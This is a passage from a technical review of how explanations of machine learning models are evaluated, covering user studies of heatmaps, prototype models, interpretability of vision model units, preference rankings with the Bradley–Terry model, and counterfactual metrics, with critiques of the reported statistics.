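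An unfaithful explainer can hide a model's flaws. If LIME had not shown the header words, the original newsgroup model might have looked as sensible as the cleaned one.

Someone who always picks the model with the more sensible explanations will be right exactly when that model is the better one. Zhang and colleagues chose their images so that it would be. In the newsgroup experiment, the better model had the more sensible explanations because the researchers had cleaned the data of the sort of words that people would find suspicious. Nobody knows how often the better model has the more sensible explanations in real pairs, so a high score in either experiment is weak evidence of how well people would choose at work.

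Other studies suggest that the problem is real. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, cites a 60-person experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to judge how well a system performed. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), people rated the written reasoning of language models. Their ratings rose more with how consistently the reasoning led other models to the same answer than with how often the answer was right, though the study compared only four combinations of models.

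Even a faithful explanation of a good model can look suspicious. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) compares two models that recognise emotions in speech, one of them trained on recordings with coughs added as a spurious cue. The explanation of that model's output marked the cough as the most important moment. The other model relied mainly on words such as "great", but the explanation of its output also gave the cough some importance, probably because the model's training data contained few coughs. An auditor who saw only the second explanation might have rejected a good model.

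Researchers could separate the ability to judge accuracy from the ability to judge appearances by including pairs in which the better model has the stranger explanations. People who judge accuracy would do well on these pairs, while people who judge appearances would do worse than chance. A control group that sees only the models' outputs and test scores would show whether explanations improve on the information that companies already have.

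### Testing a suspicious cue

Once an explanation has drawn attention to a cue, engineers can test how much the model depends on it instead of accepting or rejecting the model on an impression. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text models by collecting cases in which the cue is present but the true label is not the one it suggests. For the newsgroup model, these would be posts about Christianity that contain "Posting". If the model labels them "atheism" significantly more often than similar posts without the word, it probably relies on the word.

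Such cases can be scarce. "Posting" occurred only twice in the Christian training posts, so engineers would have to add the word to other posts and see whether the output changed. *UNMASK* also uses altered texts after the first check.

Software can also do some of the searching for cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for sounds that recur in a model's explanations. The researchers planted five spurious cues in training data, and models learned to rely on four of them. The system clearly identified three of those four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. The researchers knew in advance that these sounds were irrelevant, but in ordinary data, someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a recurring cue is a flaw or a discovery, like the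 seconds in the fraud example.

After finding a flaw, a company can remove the misleading cue, retrain the model and compare the two versions' accuracy on data from a different source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their web pages. One round may not be enough. When they removed the headers from the newsgroup posts, the model relied instead on the names of frequent posters, which would be just as useless on other websites.

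## Comparing vision models by how well people follow them

The newsgroup experiment used one explainer on two models. Some image models produce their own explanations, so changing the explanation means changing the model. Researchers have compared these models by how well people can follow their explanations. They have also compared ordinary image models by how well people can tell what individual parts inside them respond to. Newer and more accurate models have mostly done no better than older ones, and the rankings often change with the task.

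### Four methods in HIVE

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. One of their four methods was Grad-CAM, which works on an existing model. The other three are models with built-in explanations:

- BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately for every class, adds up each class's scores and picks the class with the highest total. The regional scores form a heatmap.
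- ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with *prototypes*, small patches of training photographs that stand for a class. It picks the class with the highest weighted similarity.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Each step depends on whether the picture seems to contain a certain prototype, and the last step leads to a class.

Engineers can replace Grad-CAM and keep the model if its explanations confuse people. ProtoTree's prototypes are part of the model itself, so if people find them confusing, a clearer drawing may help a little, but otherwise the engineers need another model. Ranking built-in explanations like ProtoTree's therefore also ranks the models.

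All four methods explained predictions about 200 species of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew. They also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes and ProtoTree's 511 decision points overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers showed only the most important parts of ProtoPNet's explanations. For ProtoTree, participants saw the path through the tree and made only the last two decisions themselves.

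### Believing wrong predictions

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method and pictures | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
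| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong.

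The results show that the explanations did little to help people spot errors, but not that they led people to trust wrong predictions, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers left out this control group because, with the species names hidden, its participants would have had no relevant information. But the group would have measured how often people answer "right" by default. If they do so 60% of the time without explanations, the explanations did not increase their belief in wrong predictions.

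### Finding the right answer among four

The second task showed four possible classes for one picture, each with its explanation, and participants picked the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. The table covers the bird pictures.

| Method | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's choice, model wrong |
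|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |

When the model is right, its choice is also the correct class, so a participant can find the correct class by picking the most striking explanation. When the model is wrong, identifying its choice and identifying the correct class are separate tasks. In these cases, participants using Grad-CAM found the model's choice about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but found the correct class no more often than by guessing. They could not tell whether the model was mistaken, which someone relying on it needs to know.

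Even when BagNet classified an image correctly, participants identified its choice only 50.4% of the time, although it always picks the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap. The heatmaps for the leading classes apparently look much alike.

Grad-CAM did best here, although it had barely helped people judge predictions one at a time on the same birds. ProtoTree's figure is harder to compare with the others because its participants followed branches of a tree instead of comparing four explanations.

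### Prototypes and their matches

A prototype explanation matches part of the bird in an image to a similar-looking part of a bird from the training images, and it works only if people see the similarity too. For ProtoTree, participants' similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's scores (a correlation of 0.06).

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither significant. They treated a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because they compared ratings with ranks in which 1 is the best match, so the −0.52 points towards agreement. They again conclude that people and model disagree, but the p-value of 0.12 for the −0.52 is consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, which is too few to show whether they agree.

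Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, provide better evidence. They objected that people use HIVE's fine-grained ratings inconsistently, so they asked for simple choices instead. They trained six prototype models on birds, cars and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives, using the same underlying network. Online workers judged whether prototypes showed a meaningful part of the subject, and whether prototypes and their matches in new pictures showed the same thing.

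| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Workers accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches. Good-looking prototypes in a paper are therefore not enough to show that people would accept the model's matches.

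In a last experiment, workers guessed a model's output from its ten strongest prototypes. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool. But nearly every prototype came with its class number and a confidence score, so a worker could find the answer by comparing numbers without looking at the prototypes themselves. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only input images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. On the bird images, that was true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, because ProtoPool usually spreads a decision over too many prototypes for a short explanation to cover.

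### The price of an explanation

At the end of each HIVE study, participants imagined a rival model without explanations and gave the lowest accuracy at which they would switch to it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for recognising birds, 8.2 points for a supermarket checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car.

Seeing their own scores on the task had already lowered participants' average rating of their understanding from 3.8 to 3.5, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". They were still willing to give up a lot of accuracy for explanations that had not helped them much. The question was hypothetical, and the answers may reflect what people hope for from explanations in general. A company that followed the answers literally would accept the largest loss of accuracy where errors are most dangerous, even though people who saw the explanations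 believed most of the model's errors.

### What does one unit respond to?

A more detailed approach is to look inside the model, as researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* do. A neural network for images contains thousands of *units*, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every picture. These researchers hope to understand a model by finding out what its units respond to.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can predict which images activate a unit in a vision model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit on the right of the screen and nine that weakly activated it on the left. They then chose which of two new photographs in the middle would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For example, if the images on the right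 all contained wheels and those on the left did not, participants would choose a tram over a lake.

The researchers compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units, and about 30 people judged each one. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

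People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the reference images were photographs. Larger models and larger training sets did not make the units easier to understand, and most differences between models were not significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Computer-generated images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did for all the models tested with them.

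The 80% figure depends on easy questions, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When the researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with generated images. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is a small part of its behaviour.

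### Replacing the participants with software

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test with software that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

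Here *q⁺* and *q⁻* are the new pictures that activate the unit strongly and weakly, respectively, *E⁺* and *E⁻* are the two sets of reference images, and *s* is the average similarity of a picture to a set. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability, and α adjusts the scale. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

The paper gives α as 0.16. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.65. The easiest units scored 0.99, so the software probably divides by 0.16 instead. For example, if *q⁺* has a similarity of 0.60 to *E⁺* and 0.30 to *E⁻*, while *q⁻* has 0.35 and 0.40, the expression in curly brackets is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 then gives a probability of about 0.90.

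The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the software to pick the untested units in two models that it predicted would be easiest and hardest. A new group of 236 people found them easy and hard as predicted, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also reports user studies that check computed measures of how clear a unit's example pictures are.

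Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models without human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate models tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). Within a single model, the score peaked after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

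### Units that respond to several things

Both versions of the test examine single units, which may not be the right choice because a network may represent more patterns than it has units. One unit might then respond to both wheels and cat faces, for example. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave 481 people similar trials with either single units or combinations of units, each extracted by software to isolate one pattern. The combinations were easier to understand, especially in the network's later layers.

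ResNet50 was easier to understand than the older VGG16 only when people judged combinations of units, because ResNet50's single units mix more patterns. The automated test found no systematic advantage for combinations, but it used a different method to extract them.

Some participants may also have chosen the right photograph by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, participants can pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a version of ViT.

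In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 beat this ViT by 83% to 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT leads by about 26 points to 23, and the researchers conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baseline, because ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves it less room to improve. As a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, the gains are nearly equal, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT, so the control experiment undermines the old ranking without establishing the opposite one.

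### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that nobody can solve by elimination. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was activated, and a computer-generated example. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new picture, while others described the feature in words. The features were again combinations of units, chosen because they mattered most to the model's predictions on a fixed set of 559 pictures.

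The study compared six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images, sometimes with captions.

| Model | Location score (of 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
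| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the conventional model of similar size. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which came last on both other measures. Features confined to a small part of the picture were the easiest to locate and describe.

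The location score gives 50 points to a click where the feature's activation equals its average over the picture, and the researchers treat 50 as chance. But a random click scores 50 on average only if half the picture is above that activation level. If only a fifth of the picture is above it, a random click scores 35 on average. The scoring therefore puts small features at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did well.

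People's habits are a bigger problem, since anyone who clicks on the main object will often be right without understanding the feature. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) measured how often people were right without explanations in a related task. People saw two copies of a picture with different patches covered and chose the copy that activated a unit more. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, and 66% to 68% with them. A group that clicked without seeing the explanations would have given the 2026 study a similar baseline.

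Colin and colleagues also conclude that there is no trade-off between a model's abilities and how understandable it is, because none of the correlations between the two was significant. But with six models, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. Their correlations for image classification, between −0.48 and −0.60, are close to the −0.54 from the automated test of 835 models. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that more accurate models tend to be somewhat harder to understand.

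### From single units to the whole model

Success on isolated units shows that people can recognise what some pictures have in common, but this may have little to do with the model's decisions. In the automated study, a network scored above chance even before it was trained. Its units responded largely to colour, which is easy to see, but the network could not classify anything.

A unit may also have a clear meaning but no effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about sets of pictures that look coherent, and recommends changing a feature inside the model to test its effect. Selecting features by their estimated importance, as the 2026 comparison did, reduces this problem but doesn't show how the features combine. A person who understands 50 features separately may not know which will affect the output more when they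 conflict.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, measures an explanation's usefulness by forward simulation, in which people predict the whole model's output. The measure is the difference in accuracy between people who have the explanation and people who don't. A model with clear units will not necessarily do well on this test.

People may struggle to judge a model's predictions even when its reasoning is simple, as they did with ProtoTree. Most people find ProtoTree's prototypes clear, and it combines them in a decision tree, which is about as simple as a model's reasoning can be. In HIVE, participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example of a decision tree correctly, so they understood the principle. But they did no better than chance at judging ProtoTree's own predictions, whether they rated the prototype matches or looked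 for the first step they disagreed with.

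## Asking people which explanation they prefer

Asking people only whether they liked ProtoTree's explanations would not have shown how little the explanations helped them. Preference studies are inexpensive and often find a clear favorite, but the favorite can change with the task and the participants, and it may not be the explanation that helps them most.

### Examples against heatmaps

In *How Can I Explain This to You* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 choices from 455 online workers. For each choice, a worker saw an input, a model's output and explanations from two randomly chosen explainers, then picked the explanation they thought was better. The four models classified small photographs, the sentiment of tweets, spoken keywords and heartbeat recordings.

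Five of the six explainers mark or pick out parts of the input. The sixth, ExMatchina, which the researchers wrote themselves, shows similar examples from the training data. It takes the activations *a* that the input produces in a late layer of the network, compares them with the activations *b* of each training example, and shows the examples with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

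The table shows how often workers picked each explainer when it was one of the two options. The researchers left out explainers that they could not easily adapt to a type of data.

| Explainer | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina (examples) | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency (derivatives) | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
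| Anchor (if-then rules) | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

People preferred examples for every type of input except tweets, where the nearest training examples could seem unrelated to the tweet being explained. The published margins of error (at most 5.3 points) are about what they would be if every answer came from a different person. But each person answered up to 15 questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, though not by enough to cast doubt on a win rate of 89.6%.

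### Turning choices into a ranking

A win rate depends on the opposition. On tweets, an explainer that faced only Anchor would look better than one that faced only LIME. The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this by giving each explainer *i* a strength *sᵢ* and setting the probability that people prefer *i* to *j* at

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If A beats B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. The model predicts that A will beat C in 2.25/3.25 = 69% of choices, even if nobody has compared the two.

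Software looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. It can start with equal strengths and repeatedly replace each one with

Wᵢ / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]

where *Wᵢ* is the number of times *i* won, *nᵢⱼ* is the number of times people compared *i* with *j*, and the sum covers all of *i*'s opponents. The strengths soon settle. Only their ratios matter, so one of them can be fixed at 1.

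Jeyakumar and colleagues report only win rates, but these are enough to fit the model because they compared all pairs equally often. For photographs, setting SHAP's strength to 1 gives strengths of 12.0 for the examples, 1.9 for Grad-CAM++, 1.7 for LIME, and 1.2 each for the saliency maps and Anchor. The model therefore predicts that examples beat Grad-CAM++ in 86% of direct comparisons. The order is the same as in the table, as it always is when all pairs are compared equally often. The model is more useful when some pairs are compared rarely or never.

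The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's choices. Suppose a third of people rank three explainers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, even though everyone had a firm preference.

### Why did the examples win?

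The workers had no definition of a "better" explanation. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published its reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You* (2020) alongside the paper. One reviewer asked whether SHAP would have scored higher with a sharper heatmap, and whether the other heatmaps would have done better in different colours. Two reviewers doubted that laypeople could judge explanations of heartbeat recordings.

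Examples can also hide the features a model relies on. If a model recognises aeroplanes by the sky behind them, ExMatchina shows more aeroplanes, which look like a sensible basis for the answer, so users don't learn about the sky. Heatmaps do reveal such features, which Jeyakumar and colleagues call an ironic downside because it makes people like heatmaps less.

Studies of performance give some support to the workers' choice. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that people usually did tasks better with other kinds of explanation than with saliency maps. Examples were more helpful when the images were unfamiliar and the AI was right.

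### Choosing between written explanations

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) asked workers to choose between an explanation by the language model GPT-3 and one by a person. The human explanations came from three existing collections. CoS-E and ECQA explain answers to commonsense questions, and e-SNLI explains judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Three workers judged each of 250 pairs per collection and could declare a tie.

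The researchers gave GPT-3 several sample explanations before it generated its own. In one version the samples came from the same collection, and in the other the researchers wrote them.

| Collection | GPT-3 or human preferred, samples from the collection | GPT-3 or human preferred, samples by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% or 20.3% | 78.9% or 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% or 52.7% | 45.7% or 44.5% |
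| e-SNLI | 24.8% or 63.6% | 40.7% or 49.6% |

GPT-3 went from clearly losing on ECQA to tying when its prompt contained better examples, so people's preferences depend on the prompt as well as the model. The preferred explanation may also be poor if both options are. When three workers judged each of GPT-3's explanations on its own, all three found it acceptable for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs.

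Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer and asked it to justify that answer. People could still choose between the resulting explanations, even though none of them described how a model had reached a decision.

### A favourite that changed with the task

Buçinca and colleagues asked online workers about 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong about six meals. For half the meals, it explained its judgement by showing four photographs of similar meals. The researchers call these explanations *inductive* because people have to work out the pattern from examples. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers call these explanations *deductive* because people reason from general facts about ingredients to the particular meal.

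In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five of them saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct when predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
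| Preferred when judging the meal | 37% | 63% |
| Correct about the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct about the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred a different explanation in each of the two tasks. When they judged the meals themselves, they preferred the ingredient list, even though it made them significantly worse at catching the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

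The researchers attribute the switch to mental effort. People predicting the AI's answers had to study its explanations, and they found the lists more demanding. People judging the meals could ignore the explanations and accept the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder, but 11 people are too few to show this.

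Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the preference for lists was not clearly a mistake. Taken at face value, the percentages in the table imply that lists would lead to more correct judgements whenever the AI was right more than 83% of the time, because people accepted slightly more of its correct answers with lists. A company with a very accurate model might reasonably give users the lists they prefer, unless the model's rare errors had serious consequences.

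The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations help at all. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% of the time with only the AI's answer (p = 0.02), but the significance test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent.

### Equally satisfying, not equally useful

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation on ratings, tasks and computed metrics. Guided Backpropagation calculates derivatives for each pixel but lets only positive values through, so its maps mostly trace edges. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one explainer.

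In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures from one class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the model classified correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. At the end they filled in a *satisfaction scale* by Hoffman and colleagues, rating eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that the maps are useful for evaluating the model.

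| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (of 5) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 21.3 points | 20.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 40% | 39% |
| Best score on computed metrics (of 7) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly among Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on the computed metrics. A team's choice of method could therefore have depended on which of these measures it used.

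People got nearly two in five predictions wrong, yet rated all three explainers close to 4 out of 5. The study had no condition without maps, so possibly none of the maps helped. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM's lead may also be due to its rendering. Its colours were laid over a clear copy of the picture, while LIME used a faint copy and Guided Backpropagation used none.

The researchers also tested whether people estimated the model's accuracy better when the maps scored better on the metrics. For some metrics they did, but for others their estimates were worse. These results are fragile because each metric had only 12 values per explainer, one for each class. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between classes, so a few classes that were hard to estimate could have produced the associations.

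A satisfaction scale also does not measure how much people can work out from an explanation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) proposes a separate scale for this, with seven levels based on theories of how people make sense of things. Heatmaps and lists of features are at level 1, examples of correct outputs at level 2, examples of errors at level 3, and explanations of why the errors happened at level 5. An explanation at any level can be pleasant to read.

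### Rating counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest changes to the input that would have changed the output. For the card payment that scored 560, it might read, "If the shipping address had matched the billing address, the score would have been 470 and the system would have approved the payment."

Researchers usually compare methods for generating counterfactuals with computed metrics. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception*, tested seven of these against people's opinions:

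- the number of features changed
- the total size of the changes
- how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- the distance to the nearest real cases in the training data
- how strongly a second model agrees with the new output
- how much closer the changed case is to its new class than to any other (the *trust score*)
- how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features the changes cover

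The study used 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The 167 participants answered five questions about each one they saw: whether the model's output was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating, and the correlation was modest (0.31). Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings in the mushroom dataset (down to −0.64) and several correlated positively in the obesity dataset (up to 0.52), but none correlated significantly in the heart disease dataset.

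Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom dataset. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, people actually preferred more changes, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. Their main conclusion, that no metric consistently substitutes for ratings, holds either way because the pattern differs between datasets.

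Combining the metrics did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations, and on average their predictions were worse than assuming the average rating every time. But with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, a formula with several metrics can easily fit noise. The study was also too small to reliably detect correlations weaker than about 0.5 within a dataset. It is good evidence that none of these metrics closely tracks ratings, but weaker relationships are still possible.

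Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, had more success predicting satisfaction from other ratings. In their data, 206 people had rated 30 counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors were feasibility (whether someone could make the change) and trust that the change would work. The other five qualities alone still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

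This is an easier task, because someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it highly on everything. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers to all five questions, so asking five revealed little more than asking one. Still, the importance of feasibility suggests that the metrics did badly partly because none of the seven measures whether a person could make the change.

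### Experienced and inexperienced raters

A ranking by preference also depends on who takes part. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a study in which 148 students and researchers looked at explanations of how image models had recognised ten well-known animals and could choose up to two favourites for each picture. ProtoPNet, the prototype model from HIVE, received 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for visual concepts that recur across pictures, received 763. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture to see how the output changes, received 643.

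People with experience of explainable AI preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without it preferred ACE. The overall winner could therefore have been different if the sample had included more beginners. Stefanowski does not report how large the two groups were or how much their preferences differed. Experience was also one of several characteristics analysed, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

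The survey also asked which parts of each animal people considered important for recognising it, and people tended to prefer explanations that matched their answers. For example, those who expected a trunk on an elephant tended to choose ACE, and those who expected stripes on a zebra or tiger tended to choose ProtoPNet. As in the experiments with highlighted words, people's expectations influenced their judgements.

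### Software that predicts ratings

Collecting new ratings for every explainer is expensive, so some researchers train software to predict them, and others ask language models to do the rating. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents one such predictor, PASTA. For the study, 24 people in India rated explanations from 20 explainers on a scale from 1 to 5, with five people rating each explanation. The first of six questions was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the predicted class.

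The researchers report 633,000 ratings, which would mean about 4,400 explanations per person. Their appendix gives 147 per person, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

To score a heatmap, PASTA lays it over the picture and passes the result through an existing model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. A small network trained on the ratings then predicts the most common answer among the five raters. PASTA expresses concept-based explanations as sentences and processes them the same way, so it can compare them with heatmaps.

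The researchers tested PASTA on pictures and explainers that it had not seen in training. They used a weighted kappa to measure agreement with the raters' most common answer. This measure corrects for chance agreement, as Fleiss' kappa does, but counts large disagreements more heavily. On the first question, the best version of PASTA reached 0.47, compared with 0.85 for a single human rater. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, it reached 0.24, compared with 0.73. The human figures are somewhat inflated because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common one, but the gap is large.

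Kazmierczak and colleagues also compare PASTA's ranking of three explainers with that of an earlier benchmark. Both rankings put Guided Backpropagation last, but the benchmark puts RISE ahead of Grad-CAM, while PASTA puts Grad-CAM very slightly ahead (3.15 to 3.11). The rankings therefore differ, although Kazmierczak and colleagues report that they match.

A predicted rating becomes risky when researchers use it as a target. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE so that it weighted each partly hidden picture by

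λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × the model's score for the class

The method is ordinary RISE when λ is 0. A moderate λ made the heatmaps slightly more precise. When λ was 1, the model's score had no effect, and the heatmaps marked irrelevant areas and missed relevant ones. The researchers warn that an explainer built this way neglects what the model does.

In another test, the researchers used PASTA to pick the highest-scoring explanation for each picture and found no loss of faithfulness. But average faithfulness was already so low that it had little room to fall. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.058 for all the explanations and 0.063 for the selected ones.

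Wiegreffe and colleagues used human judgements for a more limited purpose, to train a filter that picks out acceptable explanations. They had GPT-3 write five explanations for each case and asked workers whether each was acceptable. For 79.5% of the commonsense questions, all three workers accepted at least one. The filter trained on these yes-or-no judgements found acceptable explanations better than simpler methods did. However, the judgements correlated more with good grammar (0.31) than with new information (0.05), so a filter trained on them may also favour grammar over new information.

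### Preference and faithfulness

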